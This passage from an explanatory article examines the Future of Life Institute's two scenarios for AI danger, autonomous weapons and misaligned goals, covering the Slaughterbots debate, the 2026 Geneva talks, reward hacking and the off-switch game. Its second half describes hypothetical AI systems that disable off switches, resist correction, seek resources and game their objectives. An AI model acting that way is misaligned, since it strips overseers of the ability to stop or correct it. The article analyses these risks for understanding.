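# The Future of Life Institute's Two Scenarios for How AI Could Be Dangerous

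## What the page says, where its wording came from and who copied it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nuclear weapons. According to the online chronology *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, the physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded it in March 2014 with four others, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna. That May it held its first public event, a panel discussion at MIT, which is still on its website as *The Future of Technology* (2014). The panel's subtitle was "Benefits and Risks", a phrase FLI later reused for its introductory pages on biotechnology and AI.

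The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* is a primer for general readers that begins with a definition of AI and ends with a long reading list. In a few paragraphs under the heading "How can AI be dangerous?", FLI writes that experts think two scenarios most likely. In one, people program an AI to do something devastating. In the other, people program it to do something beneficial and it develops a destructive method of achieving its goal. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Our content* still listed the page under "Essential reading" and placed it first among FLI's most popular posts.

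### The two scenarios

FLI's argument relies on four terms. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FLI also calls "strong AI", matches or beats people at nearly every cognitive task. A superintelligence is far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people want.

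The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing smarter AI is itself a cognitive task. An AGI that outdoes people at every cognitive task could therefore design a better AI, which could design a better one still, and this "recursive self-improvement" might produce a superintelligence that leaves human intellect far behind. FLI thinks such a system might help end war, disease and poverty. It also reports some experts' fear that strong AI might be the last big event in human history, unless people align its goals with their own beforehand.

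Before describing the scenarios, FLI writes that most researchers do not expect a superintelligent AI to show love or hate, or to become benevolent or malevolent of its own accord. The two scenarios therefore describe other sources of danger.

In the first scenario, the danger comes from what people build the system to do. FLI's example is autonomous weapons, AI systems "that are programmed to kill", and it raises three worries about them. The wrong person could use such weapons to cause mass casualties. An arms race could lead to an AI war that nobody intended. And because designers would want to stop an enemy from disabling the weapons, they would make them very hard to "turn off", so their own side might lose control of them too. Only the first worry requires someone with malicious intent. FLI adds that the risk already exists with narrow AI and grows as systems become more intelligent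 and autonomous.

FLI writes that the second scenario can happen "whenever we fail to fully align the AI's goals with ours", a task it calls "strikingly difficult". In one example, a passenger tells an obedient intelligent car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". In the other, a superintelligent system carrying out an ambitious geoengineering project wrecks the ecosystem as a side effect and treats human attempts to stop it as a threat.

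The two examples differ greatly. The car needs only narrow AI, it follows its instructions, and the harm ends when it reaches the airport. The geoengineering system is a superintelligence that resists correction. FLI draws the same lesson from both, that the concern "isn't malevolence but competence", and illustrates it with a builder who floods an anthill without hating ants.

FLI neither names the experts who think these scenarios most likely nor cites a survey. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to FLI's January 2015 open letter on AI research, gave an interview that month for Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He wanted research to ensure that systems with high-level goals do not reach them in ways nobody anticipated, as in FLI's car example, but said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for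 us". One interview cannot establish what the field thought, but it suggests that experts agreed more about the car than about the superintelligence.

### The myths page

The insistence that AI need not hate anyone makes more sense given the press coverage of the time. Popular Science complained that the BBC and the technology site CNET had turned a mild letter about research priorities into a warning of doom. It also reported that Krakovna was alarmed by the focus on superintelligence. FLI answered this kind of coverage at length in a companion page, *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*.

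Some of the myths concern timing. FLI says it is a mistake to be certain either that superhuman AI will arrive this century or that it will not. It cites the founders of AI research as optimists who were wrong, since in the 1950s they expected a significant advance from ten men working for two months. Its example of a mistaken sceptic is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Another myth is that only people ignorant of AI worry about it. FLI replies that a non-negligible risk is enough to justify a modest investment in safety research, just as it is enough to justify buying home insurance.

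The part of the page most relevant to the two scenarios covers consciousness, evil and robots. FLI treats consciousness as irrelevant to the risk, because a driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same harm whether or not it feels anything. It calls evil a "red herring", because a very capable system with the wrong goals is dangerous without being evil. Some people object that machines cannot have goals at all. FLI replies that a heat-seeking missile's behaviour is most simply explained as having the goal of hitting a target, and that anyone it is chasing has reason to worry, whether or not philosophers would call that a goal. FLI also says that a superintelligence would not need a robot body, because with an internet connection it could outsmart financial markets, or pay and manipulate people to do its work.

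The main page now also carries this whole text, with one difference. The companion page has the typo "with great certainly", while the main page has "with great certainty", probably because somebody corrected it when copying the text across.

### An earlier version of the pair

Both scenarios appear in plainer form in the Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015), where FLI addresses whether AI systems might become malevolent or self-aware, and why people could not simply unplug them. FLI first describes military systems built to kill, which their designers would make hard to unplug. It then raises "a separate concern", that people might give a capable system goals that leave out part of what they want. "Seemingly benign or neutral goals" could then lead logically to destructive actions, and the system might treat human efforts to control it as obstacles.

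That is nearly the whole structure of the later passage, including the off switch in one half and the resistance to control in the other, but the illustration is different. Instead of a car, FLI imagines someone ordered to reduce traffic congestion in San Francisco at all costs, who closes the bridges from 5 to 10 in the morning. This reduces congestion but stops people from getting where they are going.

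The FAQ presents the weapons as "one important concern" and the badly chosen goals as another, without saying that experts consider these two the most likely. Elsewhere in the FAQ, FLI does call a superintelligence with neutral or benevolent goals "a much more likely scenario", but only compared with *Terminator*-style stories.

The main page also repeats the FAQ's argument that people control the planet because they are smarter than other animals, and the myths text repeats its phrase "merely an internet connection". The Future of Life Institute's *MIRI* (2015), a profile of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has the same theme. It uses the example of a superhuman robot whose job is to make paper clips. The researcher Nate Soares explains that such a machine would probably disable its off switch, since being switched off would stop it from finishing the job.

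The FAQ and the profile are both dated 12 October 2015, which may be only the day the Future of Life Institute (FLI) moved old material to a new website. More than a dozen items in its archive have the same date, including a list of biotechnology resources. The FAQ cannot be much older in its present form, because one answer discusses FLI's open letter on autonomous weapons, which was published in July 2015.

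FLI's dates have been wrong elsewhere. Its open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), is dated 28 October, but *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it on FLI's site on 11 January.

### Who wrote the anthill comparison?

The history of the anthill example is better documented than that of the scenarios, and more complicated. In October 2015, the journalist David Pogue published excerpts from a conversation with Tegmark in Scientific American, under the title *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. Tegmark asked whether Pogue would stomp on an ant for kicks, then brought up a hydroelectric plant with an anthill in its flood zone.

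On 8 October the physicist Stephen Hawking, a member of FLI's scientific advisory board, used the same comparison in written answers to Reddit users' questions. Tegmark (2015) reprinted the answers for FLI in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. The versions compare as follows.

| Version | Date | The person | The project | The lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark in Scientific American | October 2015 issue | not "an evil ant-killer" | a "big hydroelectric plant" | design AI so that "we don't end up being those ants" |
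| Hawking, reprinted by Tegmark | 8 October 2015 | not "an evil ant-hater" | "a hydroelectric green energy project" | "Let's not place humanity in the position of those ants" |
| FLI's main page | 14 November 2015, by FLI's listing | not "an evil ant-hater" | "a hydroelectric green energy project" | safety research should "never place humanity in the position of those ants" |
| FLI's myths page | 7 August 2016, by FLI's listing | people who "don't generally hate ants" | "a hydroelectric dam" | avoid "placing humanity in the position of those ants" |

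Hawking's central 39-word sentence appears word for word on FLI's main page. The sentence before it is almost identical, but Hawking has "we're in trouble" where FLI has "we have a problem". The wording is too similar for the two passages to have been written independently.

Hawking's answers came out about five weeks before the date that FLI gives its page, but this doesn't prove that FLI copied him, because the order of publication doesn't show who wrote the words first. Tegmark must have spoken to Pogue before the magazine printed their conversation, and in it he already used the plant, the ants and the point about aligned goals. Tegmark and Hawking also worked with the same organisation, so either could have drawn on the other, or both on a shared draft.

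Hawking also advised starting research now "rather than the night before the first strong AI is switched on", and the myths text makes the same joke with programmers drinking Red Bull. The documents show only that people in FLI's circle shared some phrases.

### Date and author of the page

The page's text is undated and has no byline. FLI's listing gives 14 November 2015, but it also dates introductory pages on nuclear weapons and existential risk to 16 November, so the date may again record work on the website. FLI revised the page in 2017 or later, since the reading list includes talks from a 2017 conference. Much of that list matches a shorter and apparently older one in FLI's *About Artificial Intelligence*, including the closing thanks to another organisation for compiling part of it. The reading list therefore seems to be reused, like the anthill and the argument about control.

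An undated reading list, *Why should I care about AI Safety?*, credits the page to Ariel Conn. This is plausible because Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, reported on a conference for FLI. But this is a single outside attribution, and the page was assembled from earlier texts, so it may have had several authors. The myths text uses the first person singular ("I sympathize with Rodney Brooks"), and nothing shows that this "I" is Conn.

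### The copies

Several websites republished the primer. Futurism, a technology news site, and Pressenza, a news agency, each copied nearly all of it, including FLI's grammatical slip, "a ambitious geoengineering project". Futurism's copy also includes the sentence that begins "At FLI we recognize", and Pressenza's gives the address of the original. Neither copy includes the myths text. FLI may not have added it to the page yet, or editors may have cut it.

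SwissCognitive, an AI network, posted an extract from the primer in September 2017 and credited FLI. The extract stops before the two scenarios, so it helps to date the primer's opening but not the scenarios. A blog reposted the primer the following February as *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

A Maltese government cybersecurity site has a copy titled *How can AI be dangerous?* that doesn't credit FLI. Someone removed the sentence about an arms race and the remark that the risk exists even with narrow AI, and replaced the helicopters and vomit with ten police cars and a pending court sentence for reckless driving.

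Two of the changes alter the argument. FLI wrote that "a superintelligent AI" is unlikely to exhibit human emotions, but the Maltese version says only "AI". This turns a claim about a hypothetical system into one about every AI system, including chatbots that write affectionate messages on request. The editor also removed the geoengineering project, leaving the car as the only example of the second scenario. A Maltese reader would learn that a misaligned AI might break traffic laws, but not that it might resist being stopped.

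These copies show that the wording circulated, but not how many people read it or whether it changed what anyone believed. A similar framing elsewhere is also weak evidence of influence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides the danger in a similar way, into people weaponising powerful AI and people losing control of it, but it does not mention FLI, and writers could easily reach that division on their own.

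### What has gone out of date

The primer describes present-day AI, such as Siri and IBM's Watson, as narrow AI. FLI's newer overview, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes companies building general-purpose systems. The myths text says that most people who worry about superhuman AI think it is at least decades away. By September 2026, Axios was reporting on AI researchers who saw a non-zero chance that AI would kill off humanity within the next decade.

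The largest change is in FLI's own policy. The primer describes a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it, and says the best way to win is "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter". FLI has since called for measures that deliberately impede the technology. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In September 2026 its director of policy, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. FLI was still recommending the page as essential in 2026, with the old sentence in it.

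The scenarios have lasted better. In its newer overview, FLI still warns that militaries could lose control of a system designed to do harm, and that an AI given an altruistic task could pursue it by a destructive method.

A later insertion on the old page has disturbed the argument. In the Futurism and Pressenza copies, the examples of the car and the geoengineering project are followed directly by the moral that, "As these examples illustrate", the concern is competence and not malevolence. FLI has since inserted a short notice between the examples and the moral about "Slaughterbots", its name for lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person deciding each attack. FLI says there that the technology "is already here", whereas the first scenario discusses what such weapons *would* be like. "These examples" now comes straight after killer robots, the case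 in which human malevolence matters most.

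## The first scenario: AI built to do harm

FLI says in the notice it added to its page that lethal autonomous weapons are "already here". Whether that is true depends on how much a weapon must do by itself to count as autonomous. A weapon usually qualifies if it needs no separate human authorisation for each attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*. A person still builds the weapon, decides what it should look for and launches it. Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, told the Council on Foreign Relations that humans always play some part, and that the technology changes where they are involved.

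A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because a person, who may be on another continent, watches through its camera and decides when to fire. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2018), Scharre asked what would happen if a Predator, a drone of this type, had as much autonomy as a self-driving car and could attack without human permission. Software that recommends targets is also different, because it searches data and proposes people or buildings to strike, but a person approves the strike and a separate weapon carries it out. That distinction matters less if the person approves every recommendation after a glance.

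Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and some existing weapons are hard to classify. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* compares the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for orders, with a drone that circles an area and dives into the first radar transmitter it detects. Both choose their own targets. FLI's definition requires human targets, so it excludes the Phalanx but may cover the drone, because people operate radars. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) includes attacks on objects as well as people, so his claim that such weapons exist and are in use is easier to support than the same claim under FLI's definition.

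### Four claims in one paragraph

FLI's paragraph on these weapons makes four claims: they could cause devastation in the wrong hands, they could lead to an unintended war, they would be hard to turn off, and the risk exists even with narrow AI. Only the first fits FLI's label, an AI "programmed to do something devastating". In the unintended war, each side programs its weapons to defend it, and the devastation comes from escalation. The third claim is about loss of control and resembles the second scenario, except that here the designers make the weapons resist being turned off, whereas FLI's superintelligence resists for the sake of its own goal. The fourth concerns when the danger begins and does not add another kind of danger.

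### Mass casualties and the "Slaughterbots" dispute

In its 2015 FAQ, the Future of Life Institute predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the cheap, sturdy rifle that armies and insurgents use worldwide. It called them ideal for assassinations, subduing populations and killing members of a particular ethnic group.

The argument that autonomous weapons could cause mass casualties depends on scale. According to the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016), the main strategic effect of these weapons is that an attacker can do more damage simply by having more of them, not that they fight better than soldiers. A few people might be able to launch a thousand autonomous drones, whereas a thousand rifles need a thousand people to fire them. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* classifies small, cheap autonomous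 drones as a new category of weapons of mass destruction.

FLI and Russell dramatised this idea in *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film released in November 2017. An executive shows off palm-sized drones that recognise faces and carry a small explosive charge, and boasts that $25 million worth of them could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of Congress and student activists.

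Scharre, who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), replied the following month in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017), he called the film effective propaganda but a failure as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology exists. What he disputed were four assumptions, which Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, quotes in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018):

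- Governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre wrote that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack and ensnare small drones, and that chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He proposed several layers of defence against the film's heavier drones, which blast holes in walls so that others can get in. He doubted that a ban would help, because the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons is already too common to control.

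Marks goes further and wants governments to develop such weapons. He argues that treaties restrain only the honourable, and that fear of retaliation might deter the use of killer drones as it has deterred that of hydrogen bombs. But retaliation requires knowing who attacked, and nobody in the film knows who did.

Russell replied to Scharre in IEEE Spectrum in January 2018 with *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, written with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of FLI. They argued that autonomous weapons could plausibly become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They also wrote that the historical record contradicts Scharre's claim that a ban would be ineffective, and that expecting an unregulated arms race to make people safer is "at best, wishful thinking."

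In a rejoinder, which CNAS (2018) excerpted, Scharre observed that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because they have different expectations of politics and institutions. He also mentioned two recent attacks by non-state groups, one using 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and the other using three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker. These examples count slightly against his own doubts about coordinated attacks by terrorists, although both attacks were far smaller than one that could kill half a city.

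Events since then have supported parts of both positions. *Drones* (2024), a blog post about the war in Ukraine, reports that the war had not yet produced slaughterbots but had made precision strikes 10 to 100 times cheaper, cheap enough for individuals to afford. That supports FLI's argument that these weapons could fall into the wrong hands, although much of the drop in cost comes from drones that people still pilot. War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* found that non-state groups had used swarms sparingly.

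Defence is harder than the remark about chicken wire suggests, especially for a crowd in the open. Scientific American notes that a radar sensitive enough to detect small drones will also pick up birds. The security researcher Nicholas Weaver adds that governments cannot spread secret military equipment across their cities, and he calls defending the public a hard research problem. But even *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, which takes the mass-casualty threat very seriously, concedes that few of today's drones get past the defences. It warns that some of these defences work only because a person is guiding the drone. Jamming, for example, cuts the radio link to the pilot, which an autonomous drone doesn't need.

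In the comments on *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, several readers made objections close to Scharre's. They wrote that terrorists who want to kill at random already have simpler methods, and that a large drone plot would need skilled engineers and a lot of money and would have to stay hidden from intelligence services. The post's defenders repeated the Kalashnikov argument, replying that once major militaries mass-produce such drones, smugglers and friendly governments will pass them on to terrorists. If they are right, terrorists do not need to invent anything, and the danger depends mostly on what governments decide to build.

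### How an arms race could start an unintended war

Russell counted more than a dozen nations developing highly capable autonomous weapons in 2022. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, lists the United States, Russia, China, South Korea and the United Kingdom among the countries developing drone swarms. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) warns that such programmes will increasingly merge civilian and military AI research and damage trust in the field.

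The unintended war would have to come about roughly as follows:

1. A weapon that waits for a person's approval reacts more slowly than one that doesn't, so each side has a reason to remove the approval.
2. Faster weapons speed up the fighting. Officers have less time to think, which gives both sides another reason to take people out of the decision.
3. Two sets of machines end up facing each other. Neither army can properly test its own against the other's, because both keep their software secret.
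4. One machine mistakes a movement or a technical fault for an attack, and fires.
5. The other side's machines fire back within seconds. By the time officers understand what is happening, people are dead and each government may believe that the other started it.

FLI's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* makes a different argument. Wars have traditionally taken a lot of money and many lives, which sometimes discourages leaders from starting them. Cheap weapons could weaken that restraint and lead to more deliberate wars. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* covers both deliberate and accidental conflict, and suggests that some autonomous weapons may have a much lower threshold for first use or for accidental escalation.

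FLI does not cite a war that began in either way. Each step towards accidental escalation is plausible, and the pressure for speed is hard to deny, but the later steps are speculation about machines that have not yet fought each other in large numbers. Uncrewed aircraft could also make escalation less likely. Shooting one down kills nobody, so a government may find it easier not to retaliate.

### Weapons that resist being switched off

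FLI argues that AI weapons would be hard to switch off because their designers would want to stop an enemy from disabling them. If a weapon obeys radio commands, an enemy can try to jam or forge them. Designers can respond by putting all the decisions on board and making the weapon ignore outside signals after launch, but then its owner can't call it off either. Weapons already in the air would continue their attack even if the two governments agreed to a ceasefire.

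Common Dreams (2021) describes Scharre's comparison with a runaway gun, a defective machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger. The gun stops when it runs out of ammunition, and a small drone stops when its battery is empty, so losing control of one drone is a brief problem. Losing control of very many is worse, particularly if they all run the same software. Common Dreams gives the example of a single targeting algorithm on weapons across a continent, where one mistake would occur everywhere at once.

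The trade-off is real but less strict than FLI suggests. Russian forces in Ukraine have used drones that trail an optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. The journalist David Axe describes a spinning razor wire meant to stop these drones by cutting the fibres lying on the ground, though it is unclear whether it works. The design resists jamming while keeping a person in control, and a drone that loses its fibre crashes instead of seeking targets by itself.

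Armies also have reasons to want weapons they can recall, such as protecting their own troops. In *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, FLI treats it as certain that designers would make these weapons "extremely difficult" to turn off, but gives no example of one that escaped its owners' control because of this.

### Narrow AI and more capable AI

FLI is right that none of these dangers needs AGI. The drones in its film use narrow AI for face recognition and navigation. It is less obvious that every danger grows as AI becomes more intelligent, as FLI claims. An attacker who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately needs much less sophisticated targeting than an army trying to hit protected military targets, so the number and price of the drones may matter more than how intelligent they are. Better AI could also help a careful army avoid civilians. FLI's claim is more convincing for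 escalation and loss of control, since commanders will probably hand more decisions to machines as AI improves.

### Battlefield use by 2026

The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that AI-assisted weapons had already been used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The term "AI-assisted" can include a drone that steers itself towards a target its pilot has chosen, so it does not establish that any machine chose a person to kill.

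Activists make a stronger claim. They say armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in "some select instances" in conflict zones, but not yet on a wide scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The campaigners Stanciuc cites say killer robots have been "tested or used" in Ukraine and Gaza, which leaves open whether any given case was a trial or an attack. Neither The Straits Times nor ABC News identifies a strike in which a machine selected and killed someone without human approval. Most military drones still needed human control in 2025. FLI's phrase "already here" fairly describes the technology, but the autonomous swarms in its film are not in general use.

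### The Geneva talks of November 2026

The main forum for regulating these weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that has hosted discussions on them since 2014. It decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, and the Red Cross and Pope Leo XIV also wanted binding rules. After a five-day meeting in Geneva that ran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November, the members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

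*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Friday the draft had become a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone seemed to understand. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the states were considering whether to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three both were gone. The states finally decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it will be binding. A group of government experts will report in 2028.

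Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account may reflect that position. But the news reports match his account of the outcome and of Russia's role. The positions below are taken from those reports.

| Position | States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed starting negotiations on rules | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | ABC News |
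| Supported legally binding rules | about 100 states | The Straits Times |
| Wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts | France | Stanciuc |
| Backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol | Germany | Stanciuc |
| Opposed binding rules | United States, Russia, Israel | The Straits Times |
| Also resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats | United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey | Stanciuc |

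The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but conceded that one could also view it pessimistically. Tegmark complained that states had agreed only to keep talking "while these weapons enable atrocities".

Support for a treaty has grown since 2022, when Russell counted 30 countries in favour, but not among the powers whose agreement matters most. ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions on developing these weapons, as one would expect of states in an arms race. A treaty could slow that race and reduce the supply of weapons that might leak to terrorists, but it would do little about the home-made drones that worried Scharre.

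### Are weapons a good example?

Autonomous weapons make the first scenario easy to understand, because a machine that hunts people is obviously dangerous. But people can also use AI to do deliberate harm when it wasn't programmed for that. For example, someone could use a general-purpose AI system to help design a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. That person intends harm, as in FLI's scenario, but the developers built the system to answer questions and write software. The same abilities are useful to vaccine researchers and the hospital's own security staff.

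Scharre's objection to a ban on slaughterbots applies even more strongly here. He compared hobby drones to cars, which nobody proposes to ban even though terrorists have driven them into crowds. Governments can outlaw a weapon or refuse to buy it, but they cannot do the same with a tool that has millions of harmless users. Preventing its misuse depends more on its developers, who can make it refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious activity and restrict access to its most dangerous abilities.

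These cases are at least as serious by FLI's own standard of scalability, because a contagious disease or a computer worm makes its own copies, while an attacker with drones has to buy more of them to kill more people.

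## The second scenario: a good goal pursued by a destructive method

According to the Future of Life Institute's FAQ, the second scenario can come about because builders assign the goal without specifying the method, and AI systems often solve problems in ways nobody predicted. This unpredictability is much of their value, since a system that only repeated known methods would discover nothing. It also means the builders may not foresee a harmful method.

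### Literal obedience, side effects and resistance

FLI's examples cover three problems that need different remedies.

An AI is too literal when it does what a request says but defeats its purpose. The clearest case is the FAQ's example of an AI that plans to cut San Francisco's congestion by closing the bridges, when better-timed traffic lights would have helped without stopping anyone from getting around. Researchers call this behavior specification gaming, or reward hacking when the AI exploits a reward used in training.

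A side effect is damage to something the goal doesn't mention. FLI's geoengineering system might cool the planet as intended and still wreck the ecosystem. The intelligent car is partly an example of this. In *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, FLI writes that the car does "not what you wanted but literally what you asked for". But a passenger who is late for a flight does want to arrive quickly, and the car achieves that, with the side effects that the passenger is chased by helicopters and covered in vomit.

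The geoengineering system would resist being stopped only if, besides having a badly chosen goal, it foresaw that people might intervene and was able to prevent them. A reckless car that brakes when the passenger shouts "stop" is much less dangerous, because people usually discover that a method is bad by watching it go wrong.

A system that understood requests better would leave the bridges open. It might still damage the ecosystem, because the person making the request may never have thought about it. A system could also fully understand that people want to switch it off and still prevent them from doing so.

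### The airport trip in numbers

Suppose the car takes whichever of three routes has the lowest score. The numbers below are invented. The penalties are in minutes, so a penalty of 10 means the passenger would accept a trip ten minutes longer to avoid that danger or discomfort.

| Route | Travel time | Danger penalty | Discomfort penalty | Full score | Score if the designer forgets danger | Score if the designer forgets discomfort |
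|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway at the speed limit | 40 | 2 | 1 | 43 | 41 | 42 |
| Motorway at twice the limit | 20 | 60 | 10 | 90 | 30 | 80 |
| Winding back road | 32 | 4 | 25 | 61 | 57 | 36 |

If only travel time counts, the car takes the motorway at twice the speed limit. With penalties for both danger and discomfort, it keeps to the limit, even though that is the slowest trip. If the designer forgets danger, the car speeds again. If the designer forgets discomfort, it takes the back road, and the passenger arrives safely but covered in vomit. The car calculates correctly every time. A designer who tested it only on straight roads might never notice that the penalty for discomfort was missing.

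Adding penalties helps, but the list is never complete. The passenger might also object to a route with a huge toll, which the table doesn't cover. The weights can be wrong too. Dorsa Sadigh, a Stanford computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine that people asked what they want from a self-driving car say "collision avoidance". But very safe cars drive too slowly and brake so often that they make passengers sick. Sadigh has been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag.

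Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, put the problem in general terms. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In the airport example, *n* is three (time, danger and discomfort), and *k* is one if only time counts. The car will then accept any amount of danger to save a second. The word "often" is needed because this happens only to variables that affect the goal. The car would not change the colour of its seats, for example, because that would not save time.

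The wording of the goal matters too. According to the Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, Russell's claim is probably true when maximising something pushes it to unusual values, but less obvious when a variable only has to take some plausible value. "Get me there by three o'clock" is therefore a safer instruction than "as fast as possible", since many ordinary trips satisfy it. But it would become risky if the car tried to make a three o'clock arrival as certain as possible, for example by forcing other traffic off the road.

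Quanta's real-world example is YouTube, whose recommendation system was meant to maximise viewing time. Around 2018, users and computer scientists noticed that it seemed to do this by recommending increasingly extreme videos, which its engineers probably didn't intend. It is harder to establish how far the system radicalised viewers than what it recommended, but the problem didn't require a superintelligence or a strange request.

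### Why a machine might resist being stopped

The usual explanation for resistance comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. A goal-seeking system chooses the actions it predicts will best achieve its goal. If it predicts that being switched off would make it fail, it has a reason to prevent that, as Soares said of the paper-clip robot. For similar reasons, it may gather resources and stop people from changing its goal. Survival and resources are instrumental goals, meaning that they help with almost any other goal.

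In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, published in Scientific American, Russell applied the argument to a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot would have an incentive to disable its off switch even if it did not fear death.

In the Reddit discussion that Tegmark reprinted, a biologist raised the good objection that living things compete for resources because natural selection favoured those that reproduced most, and nobody has bred AI that way. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could in principle have any goals. But he cited Omohundro's argument that an extremely intelligent AI would probably still seek survival and resources as steps towards whatever goal it had.

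Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and wrote that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he didn't think they were inevitable. He was writing about "sufficiently advanced" systems, but the critical blog post *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), on a Utrecht University site, takes him to mean the kind of AI that already exists, such as a chess computer that threatens anything between it and victory. That claim would be weak, because an ordinary chess program compares moves on a board and has no way to represent its power cable.

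The argument also shows that the robot has an incentive to disable the switch, but not how strong that incentive is. Disabling the switch takes effort and may alarm the owner, so a robot that expects nobody to interrupt a two-minute errand gains almost nothing by disabling it. The incentive is strongest for a long, ambitious project that people are likely to want to stop, which describes FLI's geoengineering system well.

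Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. Quanta describes a model of this called the off-switch game, in which a robot, Robbie, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for a woman called Harriet. Robbie estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. It can also ask Harriet and let her switch it off. If every value in the range is equally likely, she will stop the booking 40% of the time, for a value of 0, and approve it 60% of the time, for an average of +30. Asking is therefore worth +18 on average, compared with +10 for booking without permission.

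Russell and his collaborators proved that Robbie will generally prefer to let Harriet decide unless it is certain what she would do. Uncertainty about its goal therefore gives a robot a reason to keep the switch that it would otherwise have a reason to disable. But consulting Harriet is less useful if she doesn't know what is good for her and often rejects bookings she would have enjoyed. Russell admits that people behave so irrationally that machines may struggle to work out their real preferences.

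### The anthill argument

FLI's comparison with a builder who floods an anthill has three premises:

1. Power: the AI can change the world on a large scale, and people can't stop it.
2. Indifference: its goals give people's welfare little or no weight.
3. Conflict: the best way to achieve those goals harms people, for example by using land or energy that they need.

If all three are true, people get hurt even though the AI doesn't hate them. The argument fails if any one of them is false. The ants would survive if the builder had only a shovel, cared about ants, or was flooding a different valley.

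Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, answers a long list of objections. Several of them, and the biologist's, attack different premises.

| Objection | Premise it attacks | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is impossible | Power | Russell compares this to a bus driver heading for a cliff who promises to run out of petrol first |
| People can just switch it off | Power | A superintelligence would have thought of that, Russell writes |
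| People can seal it behind a firewall | Power | Russell replies that no firewall is yet secure even against humans |
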